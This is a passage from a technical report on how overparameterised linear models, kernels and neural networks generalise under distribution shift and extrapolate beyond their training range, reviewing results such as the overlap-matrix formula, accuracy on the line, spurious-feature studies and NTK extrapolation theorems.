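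In 2,000 dimensions, the networks behaved as the theory predicts for the minimum-norm interpolator. Their error was lower on the first target than on the source, and higher on the second. In 20 dimensions, both shifts increased the error, but the second increased it more. The pattern was the same with hidden layers of 512 and 2,048 units.

A second experiment used 400 training examples, 10 signal directions and the factors from the table, α = 2 and β = 0.1. The shift reduced the networks' error in 4,000 dimensions but had no clear benefit in 200 dimensions, even though each hidden layer had more units than there were training examples.

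The researchers then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with between 10% and 90% of the labels flipped. Blur and noise both increased its error, but blur increased it less. The 20-dimensional networks showed the same pattern, and CIFAR-10 has a similarly low ratio of dimension to sample size.

The agreement in high dimension is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks may simply have been close to linear. With 200 examples in 2,000 dimensions, a linear function can fit any labels exactly, whereas in 20 dimensions a network has to use its nonlinearity to fit the noise. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) notes that earlier theorems on interpolating networks cover high-dimensional data that a linear predictor could also fit, and that the networks in those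 theorems behave much like linear predictors. The experiments also tested the order of the errors on the source and the two targets, which is less demanding than testing their size.

The disagreement in low dimension is evidence against a linear model of the raw inputs, but a kernel might still predict the ResNet's errors. The network's kernel has its own features, whose eigenvalues may change under blur and noise quite differently from those of the pixels.

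### Target distributions of any shape

Requiring the source and target to share their eigenvectors is restrictive, because most real shifts create correlations that were absent in training. Tang and colleagues drop this requirement and give bounds for any target distribution with finite variance. They also give conditions under which the excess error shrinks as fast on the target as on the source.

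The conditions limit how much more the target inputs may vary than the source inputs. The variance may rise only by a bounded factor along any combination of signal directions, but the conditions are loose in the tail if the source has high effective rank. If all the source's tail eigenvalues are equal, the error from noise depends only on the total variance of the target's tail, however it is distributed among the directions. In the earlier example with 100,000 tail directions, the tail's total variance is 10. A target could put all of it into one direction chosen in advance, and the expected error from noise in the tail weights would still be 0.01σ².

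The tail weights contain a little misplaced signal as well as noise, because they make up for the shrinkage of the signal weights. A target could have high variance in the direction of this misplaced signal, so a further condition limits the variance in any single tail direction. The limit is proportional to rₖ/n, so a longer tail relaxes it. If the true rule uses only the signal directions, these conditions keep overfitting benign.

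Tang and colleagues checked this with 10 signal directions, n² tail directions and shifts of up to 100 on their measures of signal or tail shift. The minimum-norm interpolator's excess error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/n. Larger shifts raised the error but didn't slow its decline.

The conditions fail when the target has substantial variance throughout the tail. In the example with 100,000 tail directions, if every direction has a variance of 1 on the target, β is 10,000 and the tail's noise term rises from 0.01σ² to 100σ².

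An explicit penalty can reduce this error, but it also shrinks the signal. Tang and colleagues show how much this costs in a case with a few signal directions of variance 1 and about √n tail directions of variance about 1/√n. On the target, every direction has variance 1. There are fewer directions than training examples, so the case concerns ridge regression and not interpolation. With a penalty ρ, the noise in the tail weights costs about

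σ²n/(√n + ρ)²,

and the shrinkage of the signal costs about ‖θ‖²(ρ/n)² while ρ is small compared with n. With ρ = √n, the noise term is σ²/4 however large n is. A larger penalty reduces the noise but removes more signal, and the best compromise is ρ close to n^(3/4), where both terms are of order 1/√n. Tang and colleagues prove that no positive penalty gives a faster rate.

Principal component regression does better. It estimates the k directions in which the training inputs vary most, then fits ordinary least squares using only those directions. It gives all other directions zero weight, so high variance in them on the target does no harm. If the true rule uses only the signal directions, and the training inputs vary clearly more in these than in the rest, the excess error falls as 1/n. With 10,000 examples and 10 signal directions, the noise term is about 0.008σ² for the best ridge fit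 and 0.001σ² for least squares in the correct 10 directions. In simulations, the error of the best ridge fit fell as n^(−0.48), and that of principal component regression as n^(−0.99).

The best ridge penalty is sometimes negative on the target, as it is on the source. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, show that for overparameterised models its sign depends on the directions in which the target inputs vary. If the training inputs vary unequally across directions and the target inputs vary equally, the best penalty is positive. It can be negative if the training inputs vary equally and the target inputs vary mostly along the true weights, because extra shrinkage then raises the target error. The interpolator has a penalty of zero, which neither case favours.

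### Directions with almost no variance in training

Principal component regression works in this example because the true rule does not depend on the tail. If the rule depends on a direction in which the training inputs barely vary, neither method can learn that part of the rule.

In the extreme case, the training inputs have no variance at all along some direction u. Gradient descent from zero builds its weights out of the training inputs, so the fitted weight along u is exactly zero. The noise can't reach this weight either. The error from direction u is therefore

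(target variance along u) × (true coefficient along u)².

The result is almost the same when the source variance is small but not zero. With n examples and a tail of m directions of equal variance, the minimum-norm fit recovers on average about n/m of each true coefficient, which is 1% for 1,000 examples and 100,000 directions. The lower bound that Mallinar and colleagues prove for the bias includes the same loss, summed over the tail. A longer tail greatly reduces the harm from noise but makes this loss slightly worse, because the fit recovers even less of each coefficient.

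Suppose two possible true rules differ only in one tail direction, whose coefficient is 0 in one rule and 1 in the other. The variance in this direction is 0.0001 in the source distribution and 1 in the target. The covariance matrices and effective ranks are the same under both rules, so they can't be used to tell the rules apart. Estimating the coefficient as 0 when it is 1 adds about 0.0001 to the squared error on a source test set, which is too little to notice among noisy labels, but about 1 to the error on the target.

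Mallinar and colleagues focus on the variance because the bias was negligible in their simulations. They report a bias below 10⁻¹⁶ in one simulation with 500 examples in 4,900 dimensions, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the design they describe. They drew the true weights at random, so about 99% of the weights' squared length lay in the 4,830 tail directions. Each of these directions had a variance of 0.005, and the fit could recover only about a tenth of the coefficients, so the bias on the source should be between 0.004 and 0.005. This is still small beside the variance term, which is about 0.24 if the noise variance σ² is 1. But if the tail variance rose to 1 on the target, the bias would rise to about 0.9.

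Even without a shift, the error can depend heavily on the true coefficients. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2025) derives the exact excess error of the minimum-norm fit when one direction has extra variance and all the others have the same variance, v. With 100 dimensions per training example, a true coefficient vector of length 1, and an extra variance of 100v in the special direction, the excess error is about 25v if the vector lies along that direction and about 1v if it is perpendicular to it, ignoring a small noise term. The error is larger in the first case because the fit's built-in penalty halves the coefficient in the special direction, where the inputs vary a lot. Both cases have the same spectrum, so the error can't be predicted from the spectrum alone.

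Even the variance term, which doesn't involve the true coefficients, requires an accurate measurement of the source spectrum. In the example with 100,000 tail directions, adding a variance of 0.01 (1% of the largest eigenvalue) to 1,000 of them reduces Rₖ from 100,000 to about 3,900 and raises the tail's noise term from 0.01σ² to about 0.26σ². In *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting*, Laitinen Imanov, Turhan and Jafarli (2026) show that this sensitivity persists in the limit by constructing changes to the covariance that become negligible relative to its overall size, yet turn benign overfitting into an excess error of about 0.17σ².

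Information about a direction missing from the training inputs has to come from somewhere else, such as a second data set. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first fit the second data set and then use those weights as the starting point for interpolating the main one. The weights from the second data set remain unchanged outside the span of the main training inputs. With 500 examples in 2,000 equally variable dimensions, the ordinary minimum-norm fit has an expected bias of 75% of the squared length of the true weights. Starting from a fit to 1,000 examples with the same true weights halves this bias but adds some variance. If the true weights for the two data sets differ by a vector as long as the main data set's true weights, the bias doesn't fall.

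When a network's features are trainable, its weight on a direction absent from the training data can still change, because that weight shares parameters with others. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyse this effect in two-layer linear networks in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. The smallest such network computes a·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and a is the output weight. Let all three parameters start at 1, let the true rule be 2x₁ + 2x₂, and let x₂ be 0 in every training input. Training only a raises it to 2, which gives the network the true rule. Training all three parameters in very small steps raises a and b₁ to √2 but leaves b₂ at 1, because its gradient is always zero. The network then fits the training data perfectly, but its coefficient for x₂ is about 1.41 instead of 2.

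Kumar and colleagues found the same trade-off in deep image classifiers that started from good pretrained features. Across ten data sets with distribution shifts, training every layer gave an average accuracy of 85% on the source distribution and 59% on the shifted data. Training only the last layer gave 83% and 66%.

A linear model in x₁ and x₂ that starts from the same function as the small network would leave the coefficient of x₂ at 1. The network's tangent kernel at the start of training predicts 1.5, because it accounts for the shared output weight. This is much closer to the actual value of 1.41, and the remaining gap is due to the kernel changing as b₁ grows.

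## Can a kernel formula forecast a network's error on a shifted test set?

The linear theory describes a shift in terms of the variances of the raw inputs, such as pixels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the target error that uses the kernel's features instead. The formula applies to any kernel, including the NTK, and gives the error averaged over random draws of the training set.

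### How much of each mode the kernel learns

A kernel K and a source distribution together determine a set of functions φᵢ, the eigenfunctions. Averaging K(x, x')φᵢ(x') over source inputs x' returns the same function, multiplied by a number ηᵢ:

average of K(x, x')φᵢ(x') = ηᵢφᵢ(x).

On the source distribution, each kernel eigenfunction φᵢ has a mean square of 1, and the product of two different eigenfunctions averages zero. The eigenfunctions generalise the eigenvectors of the input covariance. With the linear kernel, φᵢ is the input's coordinate along the i-th eigenvector, divided by that coordinate's standard deviation. The true rule is a sum of these eigenfunctions, or modes, weighted by coefficients aᵢ.

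Averaged over training sets of n examples, the fitted function contains the same modes, but each coefficient shrinks to a fraction Lᵢ of its true value:

Lᵢ = nηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ).

The number κ acts as a ridge penalty. It solves

κ = ρ + Σᵢ κηᵢ/(nηᵢ + κ),

where ρ is the explicit penalty. For an interpolator, ρ is zero, and the learned fractions then add up to n. With 100 examples, a kernel could learn 100 modes completely or 1,000 modes to 10% each, and the modes with the largest eigenvalues always get the largest fractions. In the earlier example with 100,000 tail directions, κ is about 10, the same as the built-in penalty s.

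### Measuring the modes again on the target

The learned fractions stay the same on the target, but the unlearned parts may become larger or smaller, because the eigenfunctions take different values there. The overlap matrix records this:

Oᵢⱼ = average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over target inputs x.

Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry of 4 means that the mode's mean square is four times as large on the target as on the source. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means that two modes uncorrelated on the source are correlated on the target. For the linear kernel with shared eigenvectors, the diagonal entries are the variance ratios μᵢ/λᵢ from the linear theory.

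The bias, which is the error of the average fit, is

B = Σᵢⱼ (1 − Lᵢ)aᵢ · Oᵢⱼ · (1 − Lⱼ)aⱼ.

Suppose the true rule uses two modes, each with a coefficient of 1, and the fit has learned 99% of one and 50% of the other. On the source, the bias is 0.01² + 0.5², or about 0.25, nearly all of it from the half-learned mode. If the target quadruples the mean square of that mode, the bias rises to 0.01² + 4 × 0.5², or about 1.0. Quadrupling the other mode instead would add only 0.0003. A large shift can therefore be harmless if it doesn't enlarge modes that the kernel learns slowly.

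The rest of the error is variance, from label noise and from the particular examples drawn. Rearranged, the formula gives it as

V = (σ² + B₀) × γ'/(1 − γ),

where B₀ is the bias on the source, γ is the sum of Lᵢ² divided by n, and γ' is the sum of OᵢᵢLᵢ² divided by n. The unlearned part of the true rule thus has the same effect as extra label noise. A shift that shrinks the relevant modes reduces both the bias and the variance, so the target error can be lower than the source error, as with the beneficial shifts of the linear theory.

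### A test on handwritten digits

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 8 and 9, labelled −1 and 1. They used a fully connected ReLU network of depth 3 with 2,000 units per layer and computed its NTK. A distribution over these images is a list of 1,000 probabilities, so finding the eigenfunctions is an ordinary matrix calculation.

The researchers kept the training distribution uniform and used the formula to choose the test distributions. They ran gradient descent on the predicted error to find image probabilities that should make the test easier, and gradient ascent to find ones that should make it harder. Images that were common in the easy test set were rare in the hard one, and vice versa. They then trained the network and ran NTK regression on training sets of various sizes. The measured errors of both methods agreed closely with the predicted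 curves. Compared with the unshifted test, error was lower on the easy distribution and higher on the hard one.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments with networks on Gaussian data, which tested only the order of the errors. Here the formula predicted the size of the errors, on shifts designed to have the largest possible effect.

In another experiment, Canatar and colleagues kept the test distribution uniform and optimised the training distribution for 30 examples. The best training images were typical 8s and 9s, close to their class average in the kernel's feature space. The optimised distribution reduced the error at 30 examples, but a distribution optimised for a small training set could do worse than uniform sampling when the training set was larger.

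These results concern a mild kind of shift, in which the images' probabilities changed but every test image could also have appeared in the training set. The coefficients aᵢ are averages over the source distribution, so the formula can't give the error outside that distribution's support without a further assumption about the rule.

The calculation also used the true labels of all 1,000 images, so it is more an explanation of the error than a forecast someone could make before collecting labels. The derivation relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. For networks, Canatar and colleagues limit it to the kernel regime, and a network of width 2,000 with NTK scaling is probably close to that regime on such a small task.

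### Does a wider model cope better?

The formula describes the kernel, which corresponds to an infinitely wide network. In *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington worked out the error on a shifted test set for finite-width random-features models, which train only their output weights. They assume that the numbers of examples, input dimensions and features all grow in proportion. The inputs are Gaussian, and the source and target labels follow the same linear rule, with noise added to the training labels.

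A shift is called hard if it moves variance from directions that vary a lot in training to directions that vary little. More precisely, the ratio of target to source variance never increases as the source variance increases, and the total variance stays the same. An easy shift does the reverse. A harder shift always increases the bias, and it increases the total error if the label noise is not too large.

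For models that interpolate, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that adding features never increases the target error. Under a hard shift, the gap between target and source error never grows either. With n examples and N features, the width affects the error only through a variance term proportional to

n/(N − n).

This factor is 1 when there are twice as many features as examples, and 0.1 when there are eleven times as many. The term comes from the random draw of the hidden layer, and at infinite width only the kernel's error remains. Extra width therefore brings the model's predictions closer to its kernel's, which may be poor on the target.

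Because the same factor appears in the source and target errors, the two are linearly related as the width varies. The slope of the line is

(ω + average of μᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)) ÷ (ω + average of λᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)),

where λᵢ and μᵢ are the source and target variances along training direction i, Lᵢ is again a learned fraction, and ω measures the nonlinear part of the hidden units. For ReLU units and inputs with an average variance of 1, ω is about 0.36.

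Suppose half the directions have a variance of 1.5 in the source and 0.5 in the target, the other half have the reverse, and there are twice as many examples as dimensions. The learned fractions are then about 84% and 63%, and the slope is 1.18. If extra width reduces the source error by 0.10, it reduces the target error by about 0.12. The slope is always at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy one. Tripuraneni and colleagues found the same pattern in published results for ImageNet classifiers, with a slope of 1.37 for greyscale images and 0.95 for a set of images on which human annotators agreed strongly.

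### Accuracy on the line

Much more evidence for linear relations comes from trained networks. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the source. They transformed both accuracies with the probit function, which converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. On many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, 99.6% on the similar ImageNet-V2, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years.

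Kernel machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers and deep networks all lay on the same line for the CIFAR-10 reproductions, as did models trained for different lengths of time or on as little as 1% of the data. In the theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues, only the width varies. The slope it predicts depends on the learned fractions and on the type of hidden unit, so the theorem doesn't explain why models with different training sets or architectures should share a line.

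It also means that accuracy on the line is not evidence that a kernel governs networks. For these shifts, source accuracy alone predicts target accuracy very well, once a few other models have been tested on the target to fit the line. A forecast based on a network's kernel would have to add something to that prediction.

Miller and colleagues offer an explanation for linear classifiers. They model each class as a spherical Gaussian cloud, so a classifier's probit accuracy is the distance from the class centre to the decision boundary, divided by the spread of the cloud. If a shift moves the class centres to 0.7 times their original distance from the origin, it multiplies every probit accuracy by 0.7. A model with 95% accuracy on the source then gets about 88% on the target, and one with 80% gets about 72%. The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction, but in high dimensions this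 hardly matters, because a random direction is almost parallel to the boundary of any classifier trained without knowledge of that direction.

The explanation doesn't hold if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, and the experiments agree with this limit. The line explained only 44% of the variation when the researchers added independent noise of equal variance to every pixel of CIFAR-10, but 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

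The relation also did not hold on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the source data scored between about 50%, which is chance level, and 95% on the new hospital's slides.

### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten pretrained networks and retrained the last layer of each on the tissue slides for between one and ten epochs. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy. The pattern was clearer when they trained groups of classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to use different features. It disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten epochs, which is closer to how earlier studies had sampled models.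 They also found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other data sets.

Label noise can also reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was correlated with the label. When the labels were noisy and the networks fitted all of them, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean or when the networks did not fit the noise.

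They propose that, as in the linear theory, the shift enlarges irrelevant features whose weights store the noise. In a linear simulation with noisy labels, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy, because the number of wrong labels to store grew with the data. The accompanying theorem assumes that the shift is aligned against the stored weights, an alignment that the random displacement in Miller's model rules out.

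### Larger models and spurious features

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger models can be less robust. A spurious feature accompanies the label in most training examples but is not part of what defines it. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, few of the blond people are men. The researchers measured each model's worst-group error, meaning its error on the combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst. They weighted the training loss so that each combination counted equally.

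On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while wide networks that fitted all the training data exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, a model with 90 random features had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no interpolating model did better than 42.4%. In both cases the larger models had a lower average error. The Waterbirds models were random-features models, as in the theorem of Tripuraneni and colleagues, although they used a different loss. Differences between deep networks and kernels therefore can't explain the disagreement.

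Sagawa and colleagues trace the result to the preference for a small norm. An interpolator has to memorise every example that its main features get wrong, and each memorised example adds to the norm. In one of their simulations, the spurious attribute matches the label in 90% of 3,000 examples. The spurious features reveal the attribute almost perfectly, so a model that relies on them has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The core features, which depend on the label itself, are much noisier. A model that relies on them gets about 16% of examples wrong even at best, so it has to memorise about 480 and ends up with a larger norm.

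They prove a version of this for linear classifiers with many added noise features. The interpolator misclassifies at least two thirds of some group if the exceptions are rare enough and the spurious feature is precise enough. The proof requires the majority to make up more than 99.9% of the data, but the simulation shows the same effect at 90%.

Small models do better here only because of the weighted loss. Without it, models of every size had a high worst-group error. The weights make a small model treat the exceptions as common. They have no effect on a classifier that separates the training data perfectly, because training leads to the same maximum-margin boundary whatever the weights. But deleting examples does have an effect, and a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1% after the researchers discarded most of the majority examples, leaving 3.4% of the CelebA data.

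### The assumption that separates the two results

Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same on the source and the target, but in the simulation of Sagawa and colleagues the rule changes. Because the core features are noisy, the spurious features carry further information about the label on the source, and the most accurate source predictor uses both. Calculations from the simulation's settings show that this predictor misclassifies about 7% of source examples but about 54% of the exceptions, while a predictor that ignores the spurious features misclassifies 16% of each group. The large models levelled off at a worst-group error of about 55%, so learning the source rule well is enough to account for an error of this size.

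The control experiments support this reading. When Sagawa and colleagues made the spurious features uninformative, or made all the groups the same size, an overparameterised model had the lowest worst-group error. Anything that helps a model learn the source rule also helps on the target if the rule stays the same, but if the rule changes, fitting the source more accurately can make the model fit the target worse.

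In real photographs, the bird determines the label whatever the background, so in principle the rule from pixels to labels never changes. But a classifier that recognises birds imperfectly, like a model with noisy core features, can improve its source accuracy by using the background.

### Spurious features under an unchanged rule

A model can use spurious features even when the labelling rule is the same in the training and test distributions. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study labels that depend only on the core features in both distributions. Ordinary least squares with more examples than dimensions gives the spurious features a weight of zero on average, but with a ridge penalty the average weight is no longer zero.

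Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and let the label equal the core feature. The covariance has two eigenvectors. The sum of the features has an eigenvalue of 1.8, and their difference has an eigenvalue of 0.2. With an effective penalty of 0.2, the fit learns 1.8/2.0, or 90%, of the sum and 0.2/0.4, or 50%, of the difference. Its weights are 0.7 on the core feature and 0.2 on the spurious one. The bias depends on how the two features go together in the test set:

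| Correlation in the test set | Bias |
|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.13 |
| −0.8 | 0.226 |

In the overlap-matrix theory, the difference between the features is a half-learned mode. Its mean square is five times as large on the target as in training when the correlation disappears, and nine times as large when it reverses. This is also a hard shift in the sense of Tripuraneni and colleagues, so the two theories agree. Extra width doesn't increase the error from the shift, but even an infinitely wide model keeps the error from its kernel's built-in penalty.

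Bombari and Mondelli calculate that penalty for very wide random-features models when the numbers of examples and input dimensions are similar. Even with no explicit penalty, the model's predictions approach those of linear ridge regression, including on inputs with a different covariance. The penalty grows with the nonlinear part of the hidden units. With 2,000 examples and 800 input dimensions, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh units, and the model learned the spurious correlation. Almost linear units reduced the penalty to about 0.005, and the model learned almost none of the correlation. A trained two-layer ReLU network also used the spurious features of coloured digits and of boat and truck photographs when its explicit penalty was close to zero. The penalty that minimises source error falls in a range where a larger penalty means more reliance on the spurious features, so tuning a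 model on source data alone won't remove that reliance.

Interpolators can also memorise features that have no correlation with the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, trained models on images surrounded by a border of random noise. They showed each model a border from the training set with the picture blanked out. The model often returned the missing picture's label, which it could do only if it had memorised the border.

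For NTK regression, they derived the strength of this effect. When adding a training example changes the prediction for that example, the prediction for an input with the same border but a new picture changes by γ times as much. The factor γ depends on how much of the input the border fills and on the hidden units' activation function. If the border fills half the input, γ is 0.25 when the activation's derivative has only a constant and a linear part. It falls to about 0.004 when a seventh-order polynomial replaces the linear part.

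As predicted, NTK regression on digits and photographs memorised less with the higher-order units. The theory also implies that a model memorises less as its test error falls. Fully connected, convolutional and residual networks showed this trend when trained on larger datasets. This supports the direction of the kernel's prediction for networks that can learn features, but not its exact size.

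## What happens far outside the range of the training data?

Outside the range of the training data, a kernel model's prediction is still a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training points, and the training set fixes the weights. Only the similarities change as the input moves away, so the shape of the prediction far from the data comes from the shape of the kernel.

Take two training points, x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label −1. Five kernels that fit both points exactly give these predictions further out:

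| Kernel | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 5 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, exp(−(x − x')²) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.0000001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Laplace, exp(−\|x − x'\|) | 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
| NTK of a two-layer ReLU network without biases | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| NTK of the same network with biases | 1 | 1.65 | 3.45 | 6.43 |
| Normalised kernel (described below) | 1 | 1.26 | 1.39 | 1.41 |

The Gaussian and Laplace predictions return to zero whatever the labels are, even if every label were 100 higher.

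### Straight lines along rays

For a two-layer ReLU network without biases (the constants that a network adds to its weighted sums), the NTK is, up to a constant factor,

K(x, x') = ‖x‖ · ‖x'‖ · k(θ), with k(θ) = [2(π − θ)cos θ + sin θ]/2π,

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The factor k(θ) is 1 for inputs in the same direction, about 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs. Doubling the length of x doubles its similarity to every training point, so it doubles the prediction. Along any ray from the origin, the prediction is exactly proportional to distance.

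Biases complicate this slightly. A first-layer bias acts like the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the point x becomes (x, 1). As x grows, the 1 matters less, and the kernel approaches the version without biases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, turned this into a theorem for two-layer ReLU networks in the kernel regime. If a point at distance t from the origin in direction v moves a further distance h in that direction, the change in the prediction approaches βh as t grows, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The slope measured over the step differs from β by an amount of order 1/t.

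The proof uses the fact that each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and that the output is linear where no unit switches. At distance t, the extended input (tv, 1) makes an angle of arctan(1/t) with its final direction, so a random unit has yet to reach its final state with probability arctan(1/t)/π. That is 3.2% of the units at t = 10 and 0.32% at t = 100. In the table, the slope for the network with biases is 0.65 between 1 and 2, 0.60 between 2 and 5, and 0.595 in the limit.

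Any finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray, because it has a finite number of linear pieces. The theorem adds a rate, and the experiments show that trained networks straighten out almost immediately. Xu and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer on simple nonlinear functions of one, two or eight inputs. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings, they fitted straight lines to the network's predictions along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training region to ten times its radius beyond. More than 96% of these fits had an R² above 0.99, according to the appendix, although the main text says "always". An R² of 0.99 is a fairly strict threshold, since a straight line fitted between 1 and 11 has an R² of only 0.96 for x² and 0.98 for √x.

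The networks therefore failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets. For example, x² has a slope of 2 at x = 1. A network that learns it on [−1, 1] and continues at that slope predicts 19 at x = 10, where the true value is 100. With suitable settings, networks did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is nonlinear overall but linear along every ray from the origin.

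Many of these networks were trained with ordinary initialisation and the Adam optimiser, so straight-line extrapolation also occurs outside the kernel regime. It is therefore weak evidence that the kernel predicts how networks extrapolate. R² measures only how straight the predictions are, and a network could extrapolate in a straight line with a quite different slope from the one its starting kernel gives.

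The ReLU kernel depends on position relative to the origin, so moving the training data away from the origin has a different effect from moving the test point away. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, keeps the test point near the origin and sends all the training inputs infinitely far away in one direction. Kim's theorem is that the prediction of a two-layer network then becomes quadratic. A direct calculation from the kernel supports this only as an approximation. For a single distant training point, the prediction is proportional to 1 − πs + 2s·arctan(s), where s is the distance of the test point from the origin on the side away from the data. For small s this is close to 1 − πs + 2s², but contrary to the theorem, the higher derivatives do not all vanish.

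### When the straight line is the right one

If the true rule is linear, a network that extrapolates linearly can be right everywhere, depending on which directions its training data cover.

In one dimension, the kernel without biases gives inputs of opposite sign a similarity of zero. Suppose the true rule is y = x and the only training point is x = 1. The prediction is then correct for every positive x and zero for every negative x. Adding the training point x = −1 with label −1 makes the prediction correct for negative x too.

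Xu and colleagues proved the general version. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough for a two-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime to learn a linear rule exactly, if they consist of d perpendicular inputs and their opposites. For the kernel without biases, a short calculation shows why. The formula for k(θ) gives

K(x, x') − K(x, −x') = x·x',

which is the linear kernel. When every training input comes with its opposite, and their labels are opposite too, their coefficients have equal size and opposite sign. The ReLU kernel then makes the same predictions as the minimum-norm linear fit, and d independent inputs determine a linear rule completely. When the researchers computed the kernel's predictions for 100 such training sets, the test error was zero up to rounding.

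The two-point example in the table meets this condition. Its prediction at x = 10 is exactly 10 without biases but only 6.43 with them, so two points are not enough when the network has biases.

A second theorem drops the specially chosen examples and instead requires the support of the training distribution to contain a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The prediction then converges to the true linear rule as the number of examples grows. This condition is stricter than the one for a linear model, which needs only d linearly independent inputs, because a ReLU network can have a different slope on each ray.

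Experiments agreed with the condition. Xu and colleagues trained networks on linear rules with up to 32 inputs and tested them at two to ten times the training range. Errors were small when the training data covered all directions. They were much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 throughout training, or when some inputs took only positive or only negative values.

In the two-feature example from the start of the report, the second feature is always twice the first, so all the inputs lie on one line and the condition fails badly. If the training inputs include both positive and negative values, the ReLU kernel without biases correctly predicts 10 at (10, 20). At (1, −2) it predicts −0.6, the same wrong answer as the linear fit.

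### Building the right shape into the network

Changing the activation function changes the kernel and how the network extrapolates. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. Networks with tanh units could extrapolate a sum of tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but they could not extrapolate other functions. Two-layer networks with squared units extrapolated quadratic targets, but four-layer networks with the same units did not, because squaring three times in succession gives an eighth power.

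The same idea explains some successes of graph neural networks, which apply a small network to each connection in a graph and then combine the results. The standard shortest-path method repeatedly updates each node's distance by adding the length of each connection to the neighbour's distance and taking the smallest sum. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear. In the experiments, when the architecture and training graphs were suitable, networks trained on graphs of 20 to 40 nodes predicted well on graphs of 50 to 70 nodes.

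Xu and colleagues also studied a related task, finding the largest number of connections at any node. They proved that a simple graph network in the kernel regime extrapolates correctly on this task if it combines nodes by taking a maximum and its training graphs are varied enough. The usual version, which adds the nodes together, does not extrapolate correctly.

A change of input features can have the same effect. In a simulation of three bodies under gravity, the force depends nonlinearly on masses and distances, and networks with the usual features failed when either lay outside the training range. The researchers then supplied each body's mass times the vector towards it, divided by the cube of its distance. This feature contains no new information but makes the rest of the task closer to linear, and networks given it could extrapolate. The kernel explains why the feature helped, but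 the researchers needed to know the law of gravity to choose it.

### One normalisation layer stops the growth

Unlimited growth can be dangerous. For example, a network that controls a robot arm could issue an extreme command if a camera image is brighter than any in the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single layer normalisation prevents unlimited growth in infinitely wide, fully connected networks. For a given input, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation.

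For networks without it that use ReLU or similar units, they proved that there is always some finite training set for which the average prediction over random initialisations grows without limit. One way to construct such a set is to choose training inputs that are all less than 90 degrees apart. As a new input moves farther out in the direction of any training input, its kernel similarities to all the training inputs then grow together, and in at least one of these directions their contributions to the prediction do not cancel.

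Normalisation stops longer inputs from producing larger values after the normalised layer, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the input's length. It also stops the gradients of earlier weights from growing. The gradient of a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, but it is also divided by the standard deviation, which grows at the same rate, so the two effects cancel. K(x, x) therefore stays below some constant C for every input, wherever the normalisation layer is in the network.

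If the network begins with a linear layer followed directly by normalisation, its kernel depends on the two inputs only through

S(x, x') = (x·x'/d + σ²) / √[(‖x‖²/d + σ²)(‖x'‖²/d + σ²)],

where d is the input dimension and σ² here is the variance of the biases. This is close to the cosine of the angle between the inputs when both are long. The last row of the table uses S itself as the kernel, with d = 1 and σ² = 1.

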